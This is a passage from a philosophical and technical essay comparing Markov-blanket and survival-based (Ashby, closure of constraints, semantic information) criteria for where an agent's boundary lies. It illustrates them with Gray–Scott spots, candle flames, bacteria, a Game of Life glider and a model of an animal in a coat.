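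Another response is to relax the definition of a blanket. In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) allows a limited exchange between a system and its surroundings and argues that this looser arrangement is ubiquitous in high dimensions. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) describes the "blanket index" used in this work, which is zero for a strict blanket and increases as the system gets closer to one in which everything affects everything else. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, a comment on Aguilera and colleagues, Sakthivadivel (2022) grants that their derivations are largely correct on the points he discusses, and conjectures that a version based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. Beck and Ramstead also prefer paths, and they accept that systems built with a boundary do not generally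 have a steady-state blanket.

It makes sense to look for approximate blankets, because no measurement on an animal will ever show exactly zero dependence. But once screening is a matter of degree, researchers have to decide how much dependence is too much and compare the agent's edge with lines drawn elsewhere. If a line around a patch of empty water screens as well as one around a bacterium, screening does not help us find the bacterium.

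### Spots that grow and divide

John Pearson, a researcher at Los Alamos, made both measurements in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*, a preprint of October 2026. He used the Gray–Scott model, which describes two chemicals, U and V, spreading over a surface. When one molecule of U meets two of V, it turns into a third V. With u and v for the concentrations, the equations are:

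∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The first term in each equation is diffusion, which moves a chemical from where it is concentrated to where it is scarce. uv² is the reaction, F is the rate at which fresh U arrives, and F + k is the rate at which V is removed. Pearson set Dᵤ = 0.00002, Dᵥ = 0.00001, F = 0.018 and k = 0.055. At these values V gathers into round spots that grow, stretch and split in two. The spots compete for U, and some disappear. Each point affects only its immediate surroundings, so Friston's argument should work in this kind of system. The system is also large, with over two million variables on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points.

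To decide which grid points belonged to each spot, Pearson first separated high concentrations of V from low ones with a standard threshold. He marked each local peak, ignoring peaks less than 24 grid points apart. He then drew boundaries between touching spots with a method that treats each spot as a bowl, fills all the bowls at the same rate and draws a line where the water from two bowls meets. Finally, he merged fragments that clearly overlapped. A typical spot had a radius of about 21 grid points. The inside state was the average concentration of V in the spot's core, and the outside state was its average in a ring 24 points wide just beyond the edge. For the blanket, he used the flux, the net amounts of U and V diffusing across the edge.

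Pearson tested three conditions from Friston's work, one of which is that the blanket should change slowly. Over 93,684 intervals, the typical spot moved only 3% of its radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle. But although the flux changed more slowly than the inside, it changed no more slowly than the outside, so it is unclear whether the flux meets the strict condition.

Another condition is that some influences should go in and others out. In all of the roughly 96,000 observations, U flowed into the spot and V flowed out. This is weaker support than it seems, because Pearson had picked out spots by their high concentration of V, which goes with a low concentration of U. Diffusion could hardly have carried them the other way.

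The remaining condition is screening. Pearson tested it on one long run, with 96,315 observations of spots in 500 snapshots, and on 2,500 shorter runs in three batches, with 566,689, 566,012 and 288,286 observations. In the long run, the correlation between inside and outside was −0.240, and controlling for the flux reduced it to −0.190. The square of the correlation gives the share of variance that two variables have in common. By that measure, controlling for the flux removed 38 to 40% of the linear dependence, with little difference between batches, whereas a good blanket would have removed nearly all of it.

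The test for any form of dependence gave worse results. Pearson estimated conditional mutual information, in nats, on 20 samples of 8,000 observations from the long run. The last column below gives the correlation at which two normally distributed variables would be equally dependent.

| Known variables | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.075 | 0.37 |
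| Flux across the edge | 0.130 | 0.48 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 | 0.34 |

Knowing the flux made inside and outside more dependent on each other in all 20 samples. Pearson attributes this to flux being a collider, a variable that inside and outside both affect. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides, so if the flux stays the same while the concentration inside rises, the concentration outside must have risen too. He checked this explanation by replacing the flux with the concentrations of U and V at the edge, which are properties of the edge itself. Knowing them lowered the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

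The collider reading also casts some doubt on the 38 to 40% figure. Holding the flux fixed makes inside and outside rise together, which adds a positive correlation to the original negative one. Part of the move towards zero may therefore come from these two effects offsetting each other rather than from screening.

Pearson found that the failure was not explained by crowding from neighbours, changes affecting a whole snapshot, differences between family lines, or spot size. The way he had drawn the boundaries might explain it, because the line between two touching spots depends on both of them. He repeated the test on 100 snapshots using only a fixed threshold for V. The correlation given the flux was −0.259 when he left out touching spots and −0.068 when he split them and included them, so its size depends considerably on the method. Across the whole second sample, conditioning on the flux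 again increased overall statistical dependence, including nonlinear relationships, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

He also calculated Friston's kind of free energy and tracked it through 689 divisions. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, which would fit a spot that infers its surroundings. But a simple measure of how far a spot's profile differed from the average profile followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.934. The rise and fall in free energy is therefore no evidence that the spots infer anything, and it cannot make up for the lack of a Markov blanket.

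The negative result has limits, most of which Pearson states himself. He reduced inside and outside to one average each. For a fixed way of drawing the spots, averaging can hide dependence but cannot create it, so it cannot explain why the flux failed as a blanket. He also reduced the edge to a couple of numbers, and the concentrations at every point along it might screen inside from outside better. He tested for a blanket at a single instant, but a blanket may have more to do with history. Friston's equations include random fluctuations, while the Gray–Scott equations are deterministic. Pearson could not prove that his samples represent the system's long-run behaviour, and he studied one model at one setting of its parameters.

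### Blankets around nothing

Pearson then asked how much of the surroundings must be known before the inside becomes independent of everything further out. He also treated a band around each spot as known, summarising it by three averages of U and three of V, and measured the dependence between the inside and a ring just beyond the band. As a control, he repeated this for disks of the same size placed where there was no spot.

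| Dependence (nats) | No band, flux only | 8-point band | 16-point band | 24-point band | 40-point band |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Around spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Around empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The true quantity is never negative, so the small negative values are estimation errors. The figure for flux alone is higher than before because the outside ring is slightly different. A band of 24 points, a little over the radius of a spot, screens the inside almost completely. This supports Friston's claim about distant systems and agrees with the defenders who expect blankets of some thickness wherever coupling is local. But the empty disks also have blankets, and these are thinner than the ones around spots.

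A steady-state blanket is therefore a poor way to identify an individual, at least in this system, because a spot's visible edge does not form one, while a thick enough band around any patch of the field does. Pearson could compare spots with empty disks only because he had already located the spots by their chemistry. The spots do need a thicker blanket than the disks, since their dependence on the surroundings reaches about 8 points further.

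The thick band also fails to give a sensible answer about what belongs to an agent. If an agent consists of its inside and its blanket, a spot with a radius of 21 points becomes an agent with a radius of 45, covering more than four times the area. The long run had about 193 spots in each snapshot. The combined area of that many circles of this size would be 17% larger than the whole field, so some must overlap, and the same patch of chemicals would belong to two agents.

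Considering paths would probably not help here. For a fixed closed line drawn anywhere on the field, the full history of both concentrations along the line, together with the starting state inside it, determines everything that happens inside, so knowing the outside adds nothing. An empty disk therefore has as good a path blanket as a spot does while the spot stays in place.

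## How does keeping essential variables within limits define a boundary?

The operational criterion starts from what a system must preserve to survive, and puts inside the boundary whatever preserves it. A bacterium, for example, will soon die if it runs out of energy or takes in too much water. By contrast, nothing had to stay within limits for an empty disk in Pearson's simulation to remain a disk, even though the disk had as good a blanket as a spot did.

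### Survival as a matter of limits

Ashby wanted to define survival by measurement alone. This is hard because an animal's matter and energy don't disappear when it dies. But he remarked that a live horse and a dead one fetch quite different prices, so there must be an objective difference between them. He located it in the essential variables, such as systolic blood pressure. If a man's drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Essential variables also tend to fail together. Once a rat's pulse has stopped, we can predict that its breathing will stop, its body will cool to room temperature, and bacteria will multiply in its tissues.

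Write eᵢ(t) for the value of an essential variable at time t, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ for its lower and upper limits. The animal survives a period if, throughout it,

Lᵢ ≤ eᵢ(t) ≤ Uᵢ for every essential variable i

The limits make up the viability range, which *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) calls the "viability zone". Giving each variable its own fixed limits is a simplification. A chilled body needs less oxygen, for example, so the lower limit for oxygen depends on temperature.

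To find out which variables are essential, Ashby proposed starting members of a species from many different initial states and watching what follows. A large change in an unimportant variable disturbs the animal only briefly, while a large change in an essential one leads to growing deviations until the animal has become something very different. This gives a rough order of importance, which Ashby thought was enough.

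### Ultrastability and the homeostat

Ashby's recurring example was a kitten that at first behaves chaotically near a fire and later behaves sensibly. He wanted to know how a machine that obeys fixed laws could change in this way without outside correction. His answer was ultrastability, which needs two feedback loops. In the first, the system and its surroundings affect each other continuously. The second changes how the first loop is connected, but only when a variable reaches a critical value. If the new connections also drive the variable to a critical value, they change again, until the system reaches connections that keep its variables within range.

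Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to test this reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit put out a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and this current helped to turn the magnets of the other three units. A unit could also feed its current back to its own magnet. The experimenter could set the direction and strength of each incoming current by hand or leave the setting to a stepping switch, whose 25 positions Ashby had filled with values from a table of random numbers. Whenever a magnet swung more than about 45°, the switch in its unit moved to another position. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of positions.

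A simplified pair of units shows what the switches had to find. Let x₁ and x₂ be the positions of the two magnets:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b x₁

Both magnets return to the centre if ab is less than 1 and move away from it if ab is greater than 1. With a = 2 and b = −2, the product is −4 and the pair is stable. Reversing the sign of b makes the product 4, and almost any small push then sends the magnets further and further out. Reversing the sign of a as well brings the product back to −4.

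Ashby did much the same with two real units. When he reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, the magnets ran past their limits and the switch in unit 1 moved to a new setting. That setting happened to reverse the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, so the pair became stable again. When he repeated the reversal, the machine needed three changes of setting to recover.

An ordinary automatic pilot cannot recover if a mechanic connects it backwards to the control surfaces that roll the aeroplane. It will turn every small roll into a larger one until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but a large enough roll would make it change its settings. Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as one that regulates against one type of disturbance and can reorganise itself to cope with another.

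A magnet in Ashby's machine can swing past 45° without harm, but an animal that leaves its viability range dies. An animal therefore has to start reorganising while its essential variables are still well within their lethal limits.

The homeostat also has no natural boundary between organism and environment. In the experiment with two units, we could call unit 1 the animal and unit 2 its world, or the other way round, or we could count both as the animal. The choice doesn't affect the stability of the pair, which depends on the product ab. Ashby explained what has to stay within range and how a system might keep it there, but he had no rule for deciding which parts belong to the agent. Such a rule must be based on how a part relates to the essential variables, and there are three versions, each stricter than the last.

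### Whatever contributes to survival

The loosest version counts a thing or process c as part of the agent if removing it would make the essential variables more likely to leave their range:

P(variables stay in range | c removed) < P(variables stay in range | c left in place)

An experimenter can intervene on a thing to test whether it helps keep the essential variables within limits. For a bacterium in a pond, the membrane, enzymes and flagella pass this test. Unfortunately, so do the sugar in the water, the water itself and the sunlight that keeps the pond from freezing. For a candle flame, suppose the essential variable is the temperature of the burning zone. The wax, the wick, the oxygen in the room and a glass that keeps out draughts all help keep it high, so they would all be parts of the flame.

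This version includes far too much, and it can also miss parts that matter. Removing one of a woman's two healthy kidneys barely changes her chances of surviving the year, because the other takes over. To see that her kidneys matter, we must consider removing both. When a system has many backups, an experimenter would need to test groups of parts as well as single parts, and the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of parts.

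### What also depends on the rest

We can exclude the sunlight by adding a second condition, that the processes sustain one another. Sunlight helps to sustain the bacterium, but the bacterium does nothing to sustain the sunlight. Varela gave this idea its standard form in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). He required processes that depend on one another for their own production and together make up a recognisable unit in the domain where they take place. Later writers usually call this operational closure.

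We can draw a graph whose nodes are processes, with an arrow from one process to another if the first helps keep the second going. A process belongs to the network if it receives an arrow from a member and sends one to a member. In a bacterium, protein synthesis supplies enzymes for metabolism, metabolism supplies energy and materials for maintaining the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of protein synthesis together, so the three processes form a loop. The sun is outside the network because it helps keep the network going but no process in the network helps keep the sun going.

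The bacterium takes in sugar and gives off waste, which is compatible with closure as Márquez-Zacarías, Ortiz-Muñoz and Bingham (2025) describe it in *The Nature of Organization in Living Systems*: organisms are open to matter and energy but closed in their organisation. They add that most theories concentrate on how organisms build their components, although breaking components down is just as important. By this reasoning, the processes that dismantle a bacterium's worn-out proteins also belong to the network, because they return materials that other processes use.

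Operational closure alone would still include odd cases, such as two pendulum clocks on the same shelf. The clocks can push each other into a shared rhythm, so each helps sustain the other's timing, but both would keep ticking if we moved them to separate rooms. Enactive authors therefore also require precariousness, which means that each process must run down or stop if it loses the network's support. The processes in a bacterium meet this condition, although they stop at very different speeds. A dormant spore is a harder case because most of its processes have almost stopped already.

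A candle flame passes both tests. Heat from the burning melts and vaporises the wax, and the vapour feeds the burning. Hot air also rises from the flame and draws in fresh oxygen from below. If any of these processes stops for long, the rest stop too. The wax and the wick are outside the boundary, because the flame uses them up without renewing them. This is a reasonable account of what belongs to the flame, even though a flame is not an agent.

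The definition can join two closed loops into one network even though nothing in the second loop sustains the first. This happens when a process receives an arrow from the first loop and sends one to the second, because that process then has an arrow from a member and an arrow to a member. We can avoid this by requiring a route along the arrows from every process in the network to every other. A group that meets this requirement and can't be enlarged without breaking it is a strongly connected component. These components never overlap, and a computer can find them quickly, so the stricter rule excludes nearly all possible boundaries.

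Grouping processes that depend on one another can also give a boundary that is much too wide. Animals breathe out carbon dioxide that plants use, and plants give off oxygen that animals use. If the graph includes dependences this weak and slow, much of life on Earth becomes one strongly connected group. Precariousness helps only if we specify a period, since an animal cut off from every plant would have enough oxygen for an afternoon but would eventually run out. Somebody has to decide which dependences are strong and fast enough to count before we can pick out one bacterium or one woman in the graph.

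### Closure of constraints

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio make the role of time explicit in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015). They distinguish processes, in which matter and energy change, from constraints, the relatively lasting structures that channel them. For a process that turns A into B, a structure C is a constraint at a timescale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently when C is present from how it would go without C.
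2. The process does not change the relevant features of C at the timescale τ.

An enzyme, for example, makes a reaction go much faster and is unchanged when the reaction ends. The sugar also affects the reaction, but the reaction uses it up, so the sugar fails the second condition. But over hours or days the enzyme deteriorates, and the cell has to replace it. At that timescale, the enzyme is itself the product of a process that other constraints channel.

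One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. A bacterium's ribosomes assemble proteins, including its enzymes. Some of the enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane stops the ribosomes and their materials from drifting away. We need both a short and a long timescale to see these dependencies. If we watched for only a second, we would see enzymes at work but not the cell replacing them. The enzymes would seem to be just more material passing through if we recorded only the changes from one week to the next.

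The flame fails this version. The wick channels molten wax upwards and outlasts the burning of any particular bit of wax, but the flame does nothing to rebuild it. The flame rebuilds the column of hot gas that draws in fresh air, but that gas flows away as fast as the process it is supposed to channel. Even if we counted the column as a constraint, it would be only one, and closure requires at least two that depend on each other. A stone arch also fails, because each stone helps to hold up the others but none makes or repairs another.

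The table shows what the three versions include.

| A component belongs if it | Bacterium | Candle flame |
|---|---|---|
| contributes to staying in range | The cell, sugar, water and sunlight | The flame, wax, wick, oxygen and shelter from draughts |
| also depends on the rest | The cell's network of processes | Burning, melting, evaporation and rising air |
| belongs to a closure of constraints | Membrane, enzymes, ribosomes and other lasting structures | Nothing |

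The strictest version best explains why a bacterium differs from a flame, but it excludes much of what most people would say is inside the cell. The sugar the cell is digesting, the water that fills it and the molecules that carry its energy are not constraints, so they do not belong to the closure. We can include them in the agent by defining it as the organisation, which the constraints make up, plus the material those constraints enclose or channel at the time. But the flagella also channel water outside the cell, so this definition would count that water as part of the agent unless we narrowed it.

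Sarti and Citti (2026), in *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, turn closure into an equation. They describe a body by a field φ, which might be the concentration of a chemical, and place its edge where φ crosses a threshold. One set of equations applies inside the edge and another outside it. Let 𝒜 be the operation that takes a field and returns the field these equations produce. Closure then requires

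𝒜(φ) = φ

so that the field regenerates itself and its edge together. They illustrate the theory with Gray–Scott equations, the same kind that Pearson used for his spots. In contrast to a thick blanket, an edge defined by a threshold would not appear around an empty disk. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a single edge that reproduces itself falls short of several constraints that maintain one another.

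Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, claim closure of constraints for a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing grains of dust, which is certainly not an organism. The grains can form spirals that channel the flow of charged particles, and this flow produces the attraction that holds the grains together. If the flow stops, the spirals fall apart at once. Hinrichs and colleagues do not claim that the plasma is alive, and they note that laboratory plasmas depend on an outside voltage. Their description also leaves some doubt about closure in the strict sense, because it has one constraint, the spiral, in a loop with one process, the flow. Montévil and Mossio's definition needs a second constraint that depends on the first and helps to maintain it.

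### From self-maintenance to agency

A system with the right kind of closure might still do nothing about a threat until it fell apart. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production alone is all or nothing, because a system either keeps its organisation or loses it. Self-production therefore cannot explain why a situation might be better or worse for a bacterium while it is still alive. To explain this, he added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect in some circumstances that its state is heading towards the limit of viability and to act to reverse this.

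The margin m is the distance from an essential variable to its nearest limit. A system that responds only when m reaches zero responds too late. An adaptive system responds differently to a shrinking m than to a growing one while m is still positive, and its response tends to make a shrinking m grow again. When a swimming bacterium senses that conditions are getting worse, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Hinrichs and colleagues use the same example to explain a distinction from the philosopher Mark Bickhard. A flame shows simple self-maintenance, since it keeps itself burning but cannot change what it does when the wax runs low. A bacterium shows recursive self-maintenance because it can switch between ways of keeping itself going.

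Besides individuality, Barandiaran and colleagues set two conditions for agency. Asymmetry requires the system to be a source of its interaction with its environment, not merely acted on by it. Normativity requires the system to regulate this activity according to a norm. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby contributes to sustaining itself. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the patient's body, so it may satisfy asymmetry, but the patient does not regulate it according to any norm. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even very simple precursors of cells can satisfy all three conditions.

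In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) explain why it matters where a system's norm comes from. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, so all four would count as agents if agency required only a preferred state that an observer could identify. The thermostat even corrects departures from its preferred temperature, but a person chose that temperature, and the thermostat will not fall apart if the room gets cold.

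*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) defends Ashby by arguing that essential variables already supply internal norms, because crossing a threshold triggers reorganisation from within the system. This seems right for animals but not for everything Ashby's theory covers. He chose the homeostat's 45° limit himself, and the magnets' survival does not depend on it. Di Paolo used the activity of individual neurons as the essential variables of a light-seeking robot, which adapted after its left and right visual inputs were swapped. This is an impressive use of ultrastability, but the robot would not have died if it had failed to adapt. To supply an internal norm, a threshold has to matter to the system's continued existence as well as trigger a response from within.

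Barrett objects that enactive norms, as explicitly defined, only specify what an organism should avoid, although enactive authors also want to explain how its life becomes richer. If a trait makes an animal's life richer without improving its chances of survival, a membership criterion based on survival gives no reason to include whatever produces the trait. The second and third versions may still include it if it helps to sustain something else in the network.

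This does not mean that only organisms can be agents. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that being alive is not one of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency. She uses those conditions to ask whether a group, or a person together with a machine, could be an agent.

### Finding the edge of a glider

Living cells have too many parts for anyone to check every dependence. The cognition theorist Randall Beer therefore studied the glider in the Game of Life, where one can check them all. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), he treats the glider as a system that has to keep reproducing its own organisation. At each step, a grid cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and one that is off switches on if exactly three are.

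Beer counts more than the five ON cells as the glider. He also includes the OFF cells that touch them. In this diagram, # is an ON cell, o is an OFF cell that belongs to the glider, and + is a cell in its immediate surroundings:

```
  + + + + +
  + o o o + +
+ + o # o o +
+ o o o # o +
+ o # # # o +
+ o o o o o +
+ + + + + + +
```

The game's rule is a good reason to include the OFF cells. Every neighbour of an ON cell is a # or an o, so in a single step the surroundings can change what happens to an o but not what happens to an ON cell. The glider also depends on these cells being off, because turning some of them on would usually change it into another pattern.

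The immediate surroundings contain 24 cells, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways to set them. Beer divided these disturbances into those that destroy the glider and those it survives, then mapped how it responds to the second group. Suppose all the surrounding cells are off except the leftmost + in the top row. That cell has no ON neighbours, so it switches off, and the glider carries on as usual. Now suppose the only + switched on is the one at the right-hand end of the row with three # cells. Two of the o cells beside it already have two ON neighbours each, and it gives them a third. Both switch on, which leaves seven ON cells at the next step instead of five, and the two extra cells are in places that must be off for the glider to continue.

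The three versions of the criterion treat these cells differently. All 22 cells contribute to the glider's survival. The ON cells also depend on one another, because a lone ON cell always switches off. But most of the OFF cells would stay off even in an empty grid, so they don't depend on the glider in the same way. Closure of constraints is hard to apply, because every cell updates at every step and the glider lacks longer-lasting structures that channel quicker processes.

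Beer's analysis is exact and follows the glider as it moves, which a fixed list of cells could not do. But it starts with a pattern that people already recognise as a glider. The Game of Life also has no energy or wear, so a glider can be destroyed but will never run down in an empty grid, which makes it precarious only in a limited sense.

### Measuring what survival loses

Correlations with the environment can also be necessary for survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure how much a system's survival depends on them. Their method divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, with a joint probability p(x₀, y₀) for their states at the start. It then scrambles the two by replacing this joint probability with a product:

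p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀)

Each system state remains as common as before, and so does each environment state, but knowing one no longer gives any information about the other. Both the actual and the scrambled versions then run under the same dynamics until a time τ. The difference in viability at the end is the value of the information:

ΔV = V(actual, τ) − V(scrambled, τ)

V is a viability function, which measures the extent to which the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, which is high when the system's probability is concentrated on a few states. They also consider the probability that the system is in a specified set of viable states, which is closer to Ashby's approach.

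They illustrate the method with birds that hide food and remember where it is. Scrambling puts each bird in a random environment, where its memories are useless. Suppose there are two equally likely hiding places, and a bird survives the winter with probability 90% if it goes to the right one and 20% if it goes to the wrong one. If all the birds remember correctly, scrambling sends half of them to the wrong place and lowers their average chance of survival from 90% to 55%. The value of the information is the difference, 0.35.

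Rocks have a value close to zero, because swapping them between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes also have a low value, because a hurricane moved to another patch of warm sea under cool air will be much the same an hour later. A candle flame would presumably have a low value too, provided that the swap gave it another lit candle's wick and wax. The measure therefore separates birds from both rocks and flames, as the third test for a criterion requires.

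This result depends partly on the chosen examples. Kolchinsky and Wolpert take all the hurricanes from the Caribbean in summer and follow them for one hour. If the sample also included weak storms over cold water, scrambling would put some strong hurricanes over cold water, where they might well die out within a few days. Scrambling only at the start can also understate how much a bacterium depends on information, because the bacterium measures its surroundings all the time and can quickly replace what was lost. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore have a second measure, based on scrambling the information that flows in from the environment as the system runs.

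The method can also separate useful information from the rest. In one of their examples, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, but only the bit that gives the location of food affects its survival. Scrambling the other 1,000 bits makes no difference to its viability, so the efficiency is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

None of these calculations finds the boundary by itself, because researchers must first divide the system from its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers might identify agents automatically by choosing the division that maximises their measures. But maximising only the total amount of useful information could select the wrong division. If we called the left half of a bird the system and everything else the environment, scrambling would join left halves to the right halves of other birds, which would be fatal. The left half therefore has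 a great deal of vital information about its "environment", though we wouldn't consider it the agent. A search would need a further condition to rule out such divisions.

### The circularity objection

The operational criterion uses an agent's essential variables to determine what belongs to the agent. But Ashby states that these variables and their limits are fixed once we have named the species. If we have to identify the animal before we can name its essential variables, and need those variables to say where the animal ends, the criterion fails the fifth test because it would only describe agents we had already found.

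Ashby's experiment of displacing variables is only a partial reply. It removes the need to borrow knowledge from physiology, but the experimenter still has to start with members of a species and recognise when one of them has turned into something else.

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) tries to identify essential variables from the dynamics instead of listing them. An essential variable must meet three conditions: the system's actions affect it; it affects a quantity called the scale, which the theory derives from how strongly variables influence one another; and it can carry the system towards a set of terminal states. Energy reserves and the condition of tissues qualify. A language model's weights do not, because the model neither avoids nor repairs damage to them. But a researcher must already know which system is acting to apply these conditions,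 so defining a boundary this way is still circular, though less so than with a list.

Operational closure is a better way to avoid the circularity because it doesn't need essential variables at the start. We can list the processes in some region, map how they depend on one another and look for closed, precarious networks. We then ask which variables have to stay within limits for each network to keep going. In the pond, we could find the bacterium's network this way before anyone had named a bacterium. We still have to choose a list of processes, a timescale and a threshold for weak dependences. Different choices may produce different networks, which leaves open how much the result depends on the observer.

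Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid the circularity in another way. They admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, but they require one that makes sense for any physical system, such as a rock, a person or a galaxy, so using it does not depend on knowing the species. However, a universal function may not track the system's identity. They point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could lose its identity while keeping its entropy low. Limits tailored to a human would detect the change, but to set them we would have to know that the system was a human.

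We may also be able to use this definition even though it is circular. We could begin with a rough guess at the system, such as a bacterium and the drop of water around it, and ask what has to stay within limits for the whole to persist, such as the cell's energy. We would then keep only the parts that help maintain these variables and depend on the rest, which would exclude most of the water, and repeat the procedure with the smaller system. If the boundary stopped changing, and other rough guesses led to the same boundary, the choice of first guess would not matter. But different guesses may lead to different boundaries. If we started with one cell in a woman's liver, the procedure might settle on the cell, while if we started with most of her body, it might settle on the whole woman.

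## What do the two criteria say about the same system?

We can compare the two criteria by applying them to a simple model of an animal that sometimes wears a coat. The animal lives as long as its core temperature stays between 35 and 39 °C. It can produce enough heat to warm its core by at most 5 °C in one time step.

### An animal with a coat

Write x for the temperature of the core, η for that of the air, and u for the warming from the animal's own heat, with a prime for values one step later. Without a coat, the animal loses half of the difference between core and air at every step:

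x′ = x + u − 0.5(x − η) + noise

In air at 0 °C, a core at 37 °C loses 18.5 °C in one step. The animal can replace only 5 °C of this, so its core falls to 23.5 °C and it dies. (These sums leave out the noise, which we can take to be small.)

The coat has an inner layer at temperature i and an outer layer at temperature o. Heat passes from the core to the inner layer, then to the outer layer, then to the air. Each of these three links has a conductance of 0.3, meaning that it carries 0.3 of the temperature difference across it:

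x′ = x + u − 0.3(x − i) + noise

i′ = i + 0.3(x − i) − 0.3(i − o) + noise

o′ = o + 0.3(i − o) − 0.3(o − η) + noise

The weather sets the air temperature, and the animal adjusts u in response to its core temperature alone. The noise terms are independent of one another, and so are the starting temperatures.

To combine links in series, we add the reciprocals of their conductances. Here 1/0.3 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.3 = 10, so the three links together have a conductance of 0.1. Once the layers have settled, the animal loses only a tenth of the temperature difference between its core and the air each step. In air at 0 °C that is 3.7 °C, which it can replace, so it survives. The inner layer settles at about 24.7 °C and the outer layer at about 12.3 °C.

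At full heat, an uncoated animal can stay 10 °C warmer than the air and a coated one 50 °C warmer. To keep its core at 35 °C, an animal therefore needs air of at least 25 °C without a coat and at least −15 °C with one. When it is 30 °C outside, an uncoated animal loses 3.5 °C a step and does not need a coat.

The coat works only if it is already warm. A coat at 0 °C would take 11.1 °C from the animal's core in the first step, which is fatal. If the animal puts the coat on in a room at 30 °C and lets it warm through before walking out into the cold, the core's loss rises gradually from 0.7 to 3.7 °C a step and the animal survives.

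### Blankets with and without the coat

An animal walking from a warm room into the snow is not in a steady state, so we need a path blanket. Only the outer layer takes direct input from the air, and only the inner layer takes it from the core. Since neither layer takes input from both, the factorisation rule applies, and the histories of the two layers together screen the core from the air. This would change if the animal shivered at the sight of snow, because the weather would then affect its heat production without going through the coat.

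A coat with a single layer and a conductance of 0.2 on each side would keep the animal just as safe, because 1/0.2 + 1/0.2 is also 10 and the steady loss is therefore the same. But the single layer takes input from both the core and the air, which makes it a collider. If the core and the air vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the noise in the layer has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, then the core and the air have a correlation of −0.5 given the layer's temperature before and after one step, so the one-layer coat is not a path blanket.

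With the coat off, the air acts directly on the core, so these variables contain no blanket. This result depends on how much detail we put into the model as well as on the animal. If we added two layers of skin to the model, they could form a blanket as the two layers of the coat do.

### Which parts belong to the animal

The loosest operational version counts the coat as part of the animal if removing it makes death more likely, which is true at 0 °C but not at 30 °C. The coat therefore starts to count when the air cools below 25 °C and stops when the air warms up again, though the coat itself doesn't change. Oddly, it also doesn't count over a long enough period below −15 °C, because the animal eventually freezes with or without it.

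The number of layers doesn't matter to this version. As a result, the two criteria can agree or disagree about the coat in every possible way:

| Coat and weather | Is the coat a path blanket? | Does the coat contribute to survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 0 °C | Yes | Yes |
| Two layers, 30 °C | Yes | No |
| One layer, 0 °C | No | Yes |
| One layer, 30 °C | No | No |

The second operational version also requires the animal to help sustain the coat. A coat that somebody else made, and that would last for years on a hook, fails this test however cold it is outside. If the animal mends its coat, there is a loop, because the coat keeps the animal warm enough to sew and the sewing keeps the coat whole. The coat would last an afternoon without mending, so it counts as precarious only over months or years.

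This test applies to processes, and the warming of the coat passes it even without mending. The animal's heat keeps the inner layer warm, and the warm layer slows the loss of heat from the core. In the cold, neither the layer's warmth nor the core's would last without the other. The warming of the coat, but not the cloth, therefore belongs to the animal's network, just as the melting of the wax, but not the wax itself, belonged to the candle flame.

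Closure of constraints reverses this. During a walk, the cloth constrains the flow of heat, because it changes the flow without being changed by it. The coat is part of the animal if the animal's other lasting structures help to repair it, but not if it goes unmended. The warmth is excluded either way, since it is not a lasting structure. Mending makes no difference to the Markov blanket, because the equations for heat stay the same.

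### Why the verdicts differ

A blanket concerns what we can infer about one set of variables from another, while the operational criterion concerns what would happen if we removed something. The two can lead to completely different conclusions when an animal regulates itself well. If our animal held its core at exactly 37 °C in all weathers, its core temperature would have no correlation with the air or the coat for a blanket to screen off. Its heat production would still vary with the weather, but a researcher who recorded only the core might conclude that the coat was irrelevant. Removing the coat at 0 °C would reveal its effect within one step.

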